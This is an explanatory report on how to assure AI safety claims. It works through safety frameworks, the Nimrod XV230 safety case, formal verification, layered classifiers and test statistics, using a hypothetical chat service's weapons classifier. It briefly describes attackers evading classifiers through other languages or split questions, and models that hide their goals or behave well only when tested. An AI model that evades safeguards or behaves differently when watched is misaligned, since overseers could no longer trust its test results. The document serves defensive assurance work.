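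Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the best practices combined would have scored 75 percent. In risk analysis, the median was 17 percent and the best practices combined would have scored only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods for some of it.

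Part of the benchmark assesses whether a company's safety measures are sufficient. Stelling and colleagues want each framework to state the level of protection required for each sign of danger. For example, the chat company might write that if its model can answer most of an expert's questions about pathogens, the classifier must stop at least 95 percent of weapons requests. It would then have to explain why 95 percent keeps the remaining risk below the maximum it will accept. Few frameworks include the information needed for this explanation. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance.

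Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which staff outside the responsible team examine its work. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final decision. They concluded that the frameworks may be more useful to companies for improving their own practices than to outsiders for holding the companies to account.

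The scores show only whether a company's documents contain a commitment. They don't measure the quality of that commitment or of the company's safeguards, and the team says that a company's practice may differ from its commitments. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal whose first author, Siméon Campos, is also an author of the study. Someone with different ideas about risk management would have chosen other criteria. Companies also revise their frameworks, and the study has no score for OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which appeared later.

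### The safety case for Nimrod XV230

Sorting shows readers where evidence is missing, but they also need to know whether the statements that look supported are true. On September 2, 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air. It exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, whom the government appointed to investigate the wider causes, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling, entered a compartment in the fuselage and ignited on the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried very hot air.

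About eighteen months before the fire, a safety case for the Nimrod fleet had been completed at a cost of more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, a defense manufacturer, did the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from Britain's military air safety regulator, contrasts several of the safety case's claims with the facts:

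| Claim in the safety case | Fact |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only when the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout flights |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had "a leak per fortnight" |

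A reader could have labeled the first three as claims about the aircraft and looked for evidence that someone had inspected it or asked a crew. The fourth would have been harder to catch, because its writers attributed it to data from aircraft in service. Trying to fill in which aircraft and which years would have given the reader a reason to ask for the maintenance records. The people who flew and repaired the Nimrods could have corrected several of these errors, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and Haddon-Cave says very few of them even knew it existed.

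The safety case also contained a warning that many hazards were unresolved. BAE Systems' own reports had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified," according to the Review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. One of these, Hazard H73, was the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct, the hazard that probably killed the crew.

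Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of them. The team later classed hazard H73 as "Tolerable," an authorization based on almost no evidence. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologized, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

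Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief among everyone involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the Review compares the work to archaeology, because people dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for gaps in its safety. Someone with that attitude would see the 40 percent of hazards still open as unfinished paperwork, not as a reason to ask whether the aircraft should be flying.

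The 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. Crews had already seen fuel spill from the same valve during refueling, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave wrote that this rupture should have been a "wake up call." He also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. Nobody can be sure of that, especially since most of the wreckage disappeared. But even without hindsight, people could have looked in the compartment in 2005 and found that the claim about fire protection was false.

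### Work that cannot find a problem

In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017), the safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use "probative blindness" to describe safety work that raises people's confidence but could not have revealed a problem. QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case is a clear example. Its representatives had not read the reports, so they would have signed whatever the reports contained, and their signature had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

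BAE's hazard analysis, by contrast, had listed H73 as a hazard. Despite its errors, the analysis could reveal the danger, and it partly did. The ministry lost that benefit when its staff accepted the work without dealing with the open hazards. A reader should therefore judge each activity in a safety process separately, rather than the process as a whole.

In the chat service example, the engineers might spend a two-hour meeting presenting slides about the classifier to the safety committee. The committee could notice a gap in the plan, such as the unchecked photographs, but it could not discover from slides that the classifier misses a third of the requests in Portuguese. If the company cites the meeting as evidence that the classifier works, the reader can ask whether the committee would have seen anything different if the classifier had been failing.

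The committee's record also helps in judging its approval. If it has sent back three of the last ten launches, its approval carries some information. If it has approved everything since the company began, either the company's work is very good or the committee misses problems, and the approvals alone don't show which.

This idea is easy to overuse after an accident, because a good test can miss a rare fault by bad luck and look blind in hindsight. It is fairer to judge an activity by what it could have found at the time. A company can establish this in advance by writing down which results would make it delay the launch. Some blind activities are still worth doing for other reasons. For example, a manager's signature makes somebody responsible, even when it adds nothing to the evidence.

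### The dispute over safety cases

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, thinks that asking for a safety case makes this kind of failure more likely. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and explain away the rest. She wants safety engineers to try to show how the system could cause harm. Haddon-Cave similarly criticizes British military safety cases in general as "self-fulfilling prophesies" that argue for safety instead of examining what might make an aircraft unsafe.

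The Nimrod case only partly supports Leveson. The people involved believed that the aircraft was safe before anyone asked them for a safety case, so the safety case did not create that belief, though it failed to correct it. They might have looked for dangers just as carelessly. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the ministry keep them, write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

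Bloomfield and Rushby reply with a method called Assurance 2.0, which makes the search for objections part of the safety case. They use the term "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim or argument might be wrong. The forgotten phone app and the overloaded server are both defeaters for the chat company's claim that its classifier scores every reply. Whoever writes the safety case must record each defeater beside the claim it casts doubt on, and then refute it with evidence, change the system or the argument, or openly accept what remains as a risk.

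This partly answers Leveson's objection, because it gives the writers the job she wants done. But people who want to launch a product may choose defeaters that they can easily refute, and nobody can write down an objection that has not occurred to them, so it helps if someone other than the writers looks for defeaters. The Military Aviation Authority's manual, summarizing an article by the safety researcher Tim Kelly, says that the approach needs people skilled at criticizing safety cases as well as writing them, and that organizations often overlook the critics. Nimrod also shows that writing down doubts is not enough. H73 was on the list of open hazards, but listing it would have protected the crew only if the ministry had refused to sign while a hazard of that kind was open.

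Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, defend safety cases but think that AI researchers start them too late. In most of the AI work they examine, the developer builds the model first and argues at release that it is safe, largely because tests have found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which they say are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, with tests as one step among many. They propose basing the safety case on risk management, in which developers identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and control and monitor the risks from the start of development until they retire the system. They illustrate the approach with two hazards, a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and a model that deceives its developers about its goals.

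Timing affects bias because a team has more reason to overlook a problem that would be hard to fix. Kelly warns of the "apologetic" safety case, which a team writes after it has finalized the design. If the team then finds a serious problem, it must pay for a redesign, restrict how people use the system, or collect whatever evidence it has and argue that the system is acceptable anyway. The chat company's engineers will find it easier to admit that their classifier can't read photographs while they still have time to add that feature than in the week before launch.

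Starting early doesn't remove the need for tests, because a record of careful decisions during training is still a set of design claims. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases themselves. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That describes how people should write safety cases, but Greenblatt may still be right about how companies will write them under pressure to release a model.

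The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to his statement in *Nimrod Review* (2009). But Feakins and colleagues report that it considered his new name, "risk cases," and rejected it, and its regulator's manual still uses the old term. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid make a related suggestion, which is to change the claim itself. They advise writers to argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe," and to mark where more work is needed. The chat company would then replace its sentence about nobody getting help with a list of the ways people might get it, the test results for each, and the ways that no one has tested.

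## What can be learned from examining the design

The chat company's engineers can find some faults in their plan before they build anything. Suppose they intend to have staff read every message that the classifier flags. They expect ten million messages a day and think the classifier will wrongly flag 1 percent of the harmless ones, or about 100,000. At a minute each, reading those would take almost 1,700 hours a day, which is the work of more than 200 people. If the company has budgeted for three, the plan will fail however well the classifier scores messages. (These figures are illustrative, like all the others about the chat service.)

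One contradiction like this can refute a design, but reading the design alone can't confirm that it works. Engineers can sometimes also prove properties of a mathematical model of the system.

### How engineers look for hazards

Bloomfield and Rushby define a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. To look for hazards, a team needs a description of the system and its surroundings, including its users, and a list of the harms the team wants to prevent. The team then goes through the system part by part and asks what could go wrong.

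One common method, HAZOP, gives the team a list of guidewords, such as "late," "wrong" and "absent," to apply to each output. Here is what the engineers might find by applying them to the classifier's score:

| Guideword | What could happen | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The scoring server is overloaded and returns nothing | The engineers must decide whether the service waits, refuses or sends the reply unscored |
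| Late | The service displays each reply word by word, and the score arrives after the last word | The user has already read the reply, so the design cannot work as written |
| Wrong | A dangerous request in Portuguese gets a low score | Testers should try other languages |

The second row refutes the design without a test. The third only raises a possible problem, and someone has to send requests in Portuguese to find out whether it is real. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding guidewords for AI, such as "is a lie" and "is biased."

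Harm can also arise when every part does what its engineers intended. For example, the classifier may correctly give low scores to ten harmless questions whose answers together explain how to make a weapon. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed a method for finding such problems by examining how people, organizations and machines interact. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, researchers applied it to an AI system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and in both cases found hazards that nobody had recognized.

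The engineers then change the design to remove each hazard or make it less serious, and check for hazards again, because a change can create new ones. For example, if they decide that the service should refuse every request while the scoring server is overloaded, anyone who can overload the server can shut down the service. After several rounds, they should have a list of hazards, requirements that deal with them, and assumptions about the surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby write that stating these assumptions is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the engineering effort.

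The results depend on the team's imagination and on how much it counts as part of the system. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Within a day, some of them had trained it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have foreseen this, since one can often anticipate the hazards of an AI system by imagining what a malicious person would do in the same situation.

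A narrower purpose also makes the work easier. The makers of a medical advice service can list most of the ways it could hurt a patient, and they can block all questions about chemical weapons because no patient needs the answers. The makers of a general chat service have to consider everything users might ask.

### What goes into a proof and what comes out

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Engineers supply a mathematical description of the program, a specification in the same language, and assumptions about the program's inputs and surroundings. If the proof succeeds, it shows that every possible run of the program meets the specification whenever the assumptions hold. Its great advantage over testing is that it covers inputs no tester would have tried.

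The chat company could prove that the ordinary code that acts on the classifier's score meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires the service to withhold any reply that scores above 0.8. The code sends a refusal if the score is above 0.8, and otherwise sends the reply. If the score is above 0.8, the code withholds the reply, as required. If it isn't, the specification requires nothing. These two cases cover every reply the model could write.

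But computers use a special value, "not a number," for the result of calculations such as zero divided by zero. When a program checks whether this value is larger than 0.8, the result is false, so the service would send the reply. The code would still meet the specification, because the score was not above 0.8. If the engineers had instead required the service to send only replies that score 0.8 or less, they could not have completed the proof and would have found the fault. The two specifications mean the same thing for ordinary numbers. If the engineers' mathematical description of the program included only ordinary numbers, they could prove either specification and the fault would remain.

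This proof does not cover whether the scores are right. Proofs about software usually leave out many things that the system depends on. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs in its own code, but they proved nothing about the parachute, the weather or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software, so perfect code would still leave about 80 percent of it.

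### What testers found in verified software

Two groups of researchers tested software that other people had proved correct. One group, Regehr, Yang and colleagues (2011), tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. In *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers*, they describe Csmith, a tool they built to write random C programs. They compiled these programs with different compilers and checked whether the translated versions behaved the same way. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs that the compilers' developers had not known about. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

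One of these was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Regehr and colleagues found bugs in the parts that the proof did not cover, including some that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. They found none in its middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, although all the other compilers they tested had bugs there. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), a blog post, quotes them calling this result "striking." They spent about six years of processor time testing the early 2011 version and never found it producing wrong code.

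A clean result like this may be due as much to the limits of the testing tool as to the quality of the compiler. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) note that Csmith eventually almost stopped finding bugs in two widely used compilers, GCC and LLVM, and that other methods then found many more. Csmith missed some kinds of bugs, so it would have missed some in CompCert too. The comparison between compilers is more convincing than the six years, because Csmith had the same limits whichever compiler it was testing. If the proof had made no difference, Csmith should have found bugs in CompCert's middle stages as well.

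The other group examined distributed systems, in which programs on several computers work together. Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues reviewed and tested three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for their 2017 paper *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. They traced the bugs to false assumptions that the proved parts relied on, mostly where verified code met unverified code. For example, a proof may assume that unverified code passes on every network message unchanged. They then built a tool to test these meeting points that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

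Tools for analyzing programs can contain bugs too. In *Testing static analyzers with randomly generated programs*, Cuoq, Monate and colleagues used Csmith to test parts of Frama-C, a platform that analyzes C programs without running them. Frama-C was already fairly mature, but they found and fixed 50 bugs in it, and also found several in Csmith.

In both studies of verified software, the proofs held up well within their scope, and the bugs were in the surrounding parts of the system. A reader who learns that a company has proved something should therefore ask which surrounding parts the proof doesn't cover and whether anyone has tested them. For the chat service, the proof would cover a few lines of code and leave out almost everything else, including the classifier that supplies the score.

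### Layered safeguards and shared causes

If one safeguard isn't good enough, engineers often add another. Suppose the company improves its classifier until it misses 1 percent of the weapons requests that the chat model would otherwise answer, then adds a second classifier that also misses 1 percent. If the two fail independently, the chance that both miss a request is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, gives this rule for redundant components, on the condition that their failures are independent. One of its examples is a group of models that look for malicious inputs.

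The two classifiers may not fail independently. If the company trained both on the same English examples, a request in Portuguese could get past both. Suppose each classifier misses 1 percent of requests, a tenth of those misses come from shared causes like this that defeat both at once, and the rest are independent. The shared causes let through 0.1 percent of requests. Each classifier separately misses another 0.9 percent, and both miss the same request by coincidence in 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008 percent, of cases. The total is about 0.11 percent, roughly eleven times the 0.01 percent that would get through if all the misses were independent.

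Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of each layer's failures that have a shared cause. If each layer misses a fraction *p* of requests, the fraction that gets past both is approximately β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)². With *p* at 1 percent, the results are:

| Shared fraction of misses (β) | Requests that get past both layers, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1% | 20 |
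| 10% | 108 |
| 50% | about 500 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

A third classifier that also misses 1 percent would cut the figure in the first row from 10 to 0.1. But if the shared causes defeat all three classifiers, it would only cut the 108 to about 100. The company would do better to find out what the classifiers have in common and change it, for instance by training one of them on examples in other languages.

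Engineers can learn from the design that two classifiers share training data or run on the same server, but not how often this will make both miss the same request. To estimate β, they have to send the same requests to both classifiers and count how many get past both. With 10,000 requests, they should expect one if the classifiers are independent and about eleven if a tenth of the misses are shared. With 1,000, they should expect about one at most in either case, too few to tell the difference.

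Even a good estimate applies only to the kinds of requests in the test. Bloomfield and Rushby write that there is "no feasible way to validate failure independence" to the level that critical systems need, though engineers can gain modest confidence in it and can detect signs that it is absent. Some situations are hard for every layer. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, which dragged her for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this. On the chat service, an attacker who discovers that Portuguese gets past both classifiers will write every later request in Portuguese, so the second layer will add no protection against that attacker.

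Layers of protection are still useful even if engineers don't multiply their failure rates together. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants with three layers: a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that steps in to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system. Engineers base the safety claim on the shutdown system alone, which they assure to a very high standard. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, which reduces costs and disruption, and engineers don't need to know exactly how independent it is of the other layers.

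### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous AI systems to offer more than test results. They point out that OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

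The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model allows engineers to prove claims about outcomes as well as outputs. Proving that airplanes land safely under John McCarthy's program for directing landings would have required such a model.

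Dalrymple and colleagues admit that all three parts are difficult. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require defining harm and modeling everything a user might do with the advice. A specification that instead ruled out advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of the model. The paper sketches eight applications, but some of the specifications are still in ordinary English. The one for a medical system, for example, is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments.

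Dickson thinks the proposal cannot deliver strong guarantees against the most serious threats in the near term. He argues that people prove things about symbols, and that the models connecting those symbols to the world are rough. One proposed application is a system that would check any DNA sequence and verify that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting how a new virus affects a person would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Engineers would also need detailed measurements of the body to start simulating it.

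A critic whose comment appears with Dickson's essay objects that Dickson overstates the difficulty of the task. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of sequences but no simulated bodies. The critic is right about this example, but Dickson's argument still applies to the more ambitious one in the same paper. If the chat company's classifier fails, a synthesizer that refuses every sequence on a list would still give some protection, though none against a pathogen missing from the list.

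Dickson also says that supporters of the approach hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero. This fits Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal and says in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that he wants harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics." It fits the joint paper less well, whose definition accepts an upper limit on the probability of failure. Dickson answers that a machine that makes a dangerous pathogen even 1 percent of the time is not much of an achievement. This is a fair objection to a weak limit, but it doesn't show that a strict one is impossible.

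Among other replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that engineers include their uncertainty about the model in the result. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and engineers prove that a system stays safe in the model for *n* steps. They should then believe that it will stay safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A proof covering 1,000 steps supports about 90 percent confidence if ε is 1 in 10,000, but about 37 percent if ε is 1 in 1,000. Somebody has to measure ε by comparing the model with the world, just as somebody has to measure β for the two classifiers.

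They also reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the proposal only moves the problem, because developers must now persuade him that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spend the time working out the threats directly. Both points seem correct, since a written assumption is easier to criticize than a hidden one but can still be false.

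Supporters of formal verification expect AI to do much of the proof writing. Dickson agrees that AI will help with proofs but says the harder problems are in modeling and specification. Advances in automated theorem proving since 2024 have therefore mostly been in the part of the proposal he did not dispute.

The proposal is most convincing for narrow properties of systems that engineers can design from the start. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. Even for these, Dickson points out, someone has to inspect the physical machine to know that it matches the one in the proof. Nobody has yet written an adequate specification for a claim such as "users cannot get help with a biological weapon," so the claim cannot be proved.

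### Whether someone must know how the system works

Engineers who cannot prove that a system is safe might still understand it well enough to trust it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) restate their view that dependable systems need this understanding as well as tests. It also makes the tests more informative. In their longer report, they estimate that engineers who are already 95 percent confident that a system contains no faults can use a period of testing without failures to predict a failure-free period about ten times as long.

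Konrad and colleagues accept that knowledge of a model's internal workings is useful evidence, which they call the open-box principle. This knowledge can reveal failures that ordinary tests miss and suggest new tests. The "open-box fallacy" is to make it the deciding condition for using a system. They consider it unnecessary when people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient when nobody monitors the system or can withdraw permission to use it.

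They also want institutions to approve particular uses rather than whole models, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In one experiment they cite, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely than consultants without it to reach a correct answer on one complex task.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on checks outside the large language model, so they don't require engineers to understand the model before it is used. Engineers do need to understand the whole system, above all the part that prevents harm. Konrad and colleagues also allow an opaque model if someone can check its outputs. Both arguments support judging the complete system in its actual use rather than relying on a good test score alone.

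Konrad and colleagues also make an exception for models that might hide their goals. A model that can tell when people are testing it may behave well only then, so its behavior in tests would be poor evidence of what it will do later. They accept that inspecting the model's internals is probably the most direct way to detect this, and that evidence from inspection is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal, but they deny that it is sufficient.

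Disagreement remains over systems that need extremely low failure rates and have no well-understood guard. Konrad and colleagues count clinical trials, crash statistics and monitoring after release as ways to check a system, and compare approving an AI system with licensing a surgeon. If there is no plausible way to check a system, they would not let it act on its own in high-stakes settings. But surgeons sometimes lose patients, and a hospital can identify a bad surgeon from the outcomes of a few hundred operations. Bloomfield and Rushby are concerned with failures that should happen less than once in a billion hours, which is too rare for anyone to wait for statistics. The comparison with surgeons therefore works only for systems whose mistakes are tolerable and frequent enough to count, not for a system that could contribute to a catastrophe the first time it fails.

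The chat service is closer to the second kind, because one successful request for a biological weapon could be enough. Konrad and colleagues would let the head of deployment consider a launch if the company had strong results from attacks on the service, close monitoring and a plan for shutting it down. Bloomfield and Rushby would object that the guard is a trained model that nobody fully understands, so those results could support only a modest claim. The company could follow their advice by letting only approved researchers use a model that can answer detailed questions about pathogens. It could enforce that rule with ordinary software, which its engineers can read, test and perhaps prove correct, but the company would still depend on whoever approves the researchers.

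## How to test whether the safeguard works

The chat company's engineers wrote in their design document that users cannot get help with a biological weapon. Nobody can test this claim as written, because the company could always reply that an answer to a dangerous question was too vague to count as help. Someone first has to turn the claim into a prediction that could be wrong.

The whole test takes six steps:

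1. Turn the design claim into a prediction with a number. The engineers might predict that the service will answer fewer than 1 percent of the weapons requests that the chat model would answer without the classifier, and refuse fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless messages. They need the second number because a classifier that blocked everything would stop every attack.
2. Write down what result will count as failure. For example, the testers will send 300 weapons requests, and a single detailed answer means that the classifier has failed. They also have to settle what "detailed" means and who will judge it.
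3. Choose requests that a broken classifier would probably miss.
4. Fix the configuration. The testers record the version of every part, and the engineers change nothing until the test is over.
5. Run the test as planned, with all 300 requests.
6. Report every result, including runs that someone abandoned and answers that someone decided not to count.

The last step matters because a classifier that falls short of the prediction can still pass some tests by chance. Suppose it misses exactly 1 percent of such requests, so the prediction is false. It still has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 300 requests in a test. If the company runs the test ten times with new requests, the chance of at least one perfect run is about 40 percent. A reader who sees only that run will think the classifier passed a demanding test.

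In its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, similarly recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve before collecting evidence that the safeguards achieve it. It also recommends that developers plan how to reassess the safeguards after release.

### What makes a test severe

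The philosopher Karl Popper thought that people can find confirmations of nearly any theory if they look for them. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he argued that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one we would expect to fail if the theory were false. His example was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which implies that the sun's gravity bends starlight by a definite amount. Astronomers who measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919 could have found that Einstein was wrong.

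In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. To judge a test of a safeguard, a reader therefore needs to know how often a broken safeguard would pass it.

Suppose the company has raised its standard, so that a classifier now counts as working if it misses only 0.1 percent of weapons requests. A reader is 70 percent confident that the classifier meets it. Testers send 60 weapons requests, and the classifier catches them all.

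If the requests are hard enough that a broken classifier would miss 5 percent of them, a broken classifier has a 0.95⁶⁰ chance of catching all 60, or about 4.6 percent. A working classifier has a 0.999⁶⁰ chance, or about 94 percent. Out of 1,000 classifiers like this one, 700 would work and 300 would be broken. About 659 of the working ones and 14 of the broken ones would pass, so about 98 percent of the classifiers that pass would work.

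If the requests are so blunt that even a broken classifier would miss only 0.5 percent of them, about 222 of the 300 broken classifiers would pass. The reader's confidence should then rise only to about 75 percent.

| | Hard requests | Easy requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a broken classifier would miss | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a working classifier catches all 60 | 94% | 94% |
| Chance that a broken classifier catches all 60 | 4.6% | 74% |
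| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 20 | 1.3 |
| Confidence after a clean result, starting from 70% | 98% | 75% |
| Confidence after one or more misses | 12% | 34% |

Both tests would look the same in a press release: 60 attacks, none successful.

The company could try to make up for easy requests by sending more of them, but it would need about 750 clean results to match the 60 from hard requests. A working classifier would miss at least one of those 750 requests more than half the time, so finding harder requests is usually better.

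Readers will rarely know how many of the requests a broken classifier would miss. Testers can estimate that number by sending the same requests to a classifier they know is poor, such as an early version. They should at least drop any request that the chat model refuses even when the classifier is off.

Popper and Mayo would both object to part of this calculation. Popper denied that passing tests makes a theory probable, and Mayo prefers to assess how well a test has probed a claim rather than give the claim a probability. A reader who shares their doubts can ignore the rows about confidence, because the row for the broken classifier is enough to show that the easy test is poor.

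### The rule of three

Testers who find no misses still want to know how high the miss rate could be. Let *p* be the chance that the classifier misses any one request. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers look for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is about 1 percent. To support a bound of 1 in 100,000, the testers need 300,000 clean trials.

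The "95 percent" means that if the true miss rate were above the bound, a run this long with no misses would happen less than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the reader believed before the test.

A test that allows no misses can also fail a good classifier. A classifier that misses only 0.1 percent of requests would fail the 300-request test about a quarter of the time. The company can decide in advance to allow one miss, but it then needs about 475 requests to support the same 1 percent bound. Deciding this after seeing the miss would be changing the test to fit the result.

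The rule assumes that every trial has the same independent chance of a miss, that the requests are a random sample of those the service will receive, and that the judges notice every miss. An attacker who adapts violates the first two assumptions. Once he finds a wording that works, the miss rate for his requests may rise from almost zero to almost 100 percent. The bound of 3/*n* therefore applies only to people who send requests like those in the test and don't learn from the replies.

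When testing a safeguard against determined attackers, testers often measure effort rather than a failure rate, for example how many hours skilled people need to find a way past it. This is useful, but they can't convert it into a failure rate without knowing how many attackers there will be and how hard they will try.

### Failure rates too low to test

Suppose that people who really want a weapon send the chat service ten requests a day, or 36,500 in ten years. To expect no more than one detailed answer in that time, the company needs a classifier that misses at most 1 in 36,500. By the rule of three, the testers would need about 110,000 trials without a miss to support that rate, even if attackers didn't adapt. A computer could send the requests in a day, but an expert who spent five minutes judging each reply would need more than four years of full-time work.

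Aircraft engineers face a much larger version of this problem. Their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is more reasonable than it sounds, because it still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to show by testing that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Engineers should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure if they test one copy of such a system, or 114 years if they test 10,000 copies at once.

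Butler and Finelli then examine two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the trend in the failure rate. They tried this on data from six programs whose bugs other researchers had removed one at a time. For one program, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the trend reached the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

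The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among their outputs. Like adding a second classifier, this helps most if the failures are independent. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Nobody could run that experiment on very reliable versions. Two of them might fail together once in ten million hours, which is far too often for an aircraft, but engineers could test for a century without seeing it happen.

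Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by asking what someone should believe after a period of perfect operation. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system, and it runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

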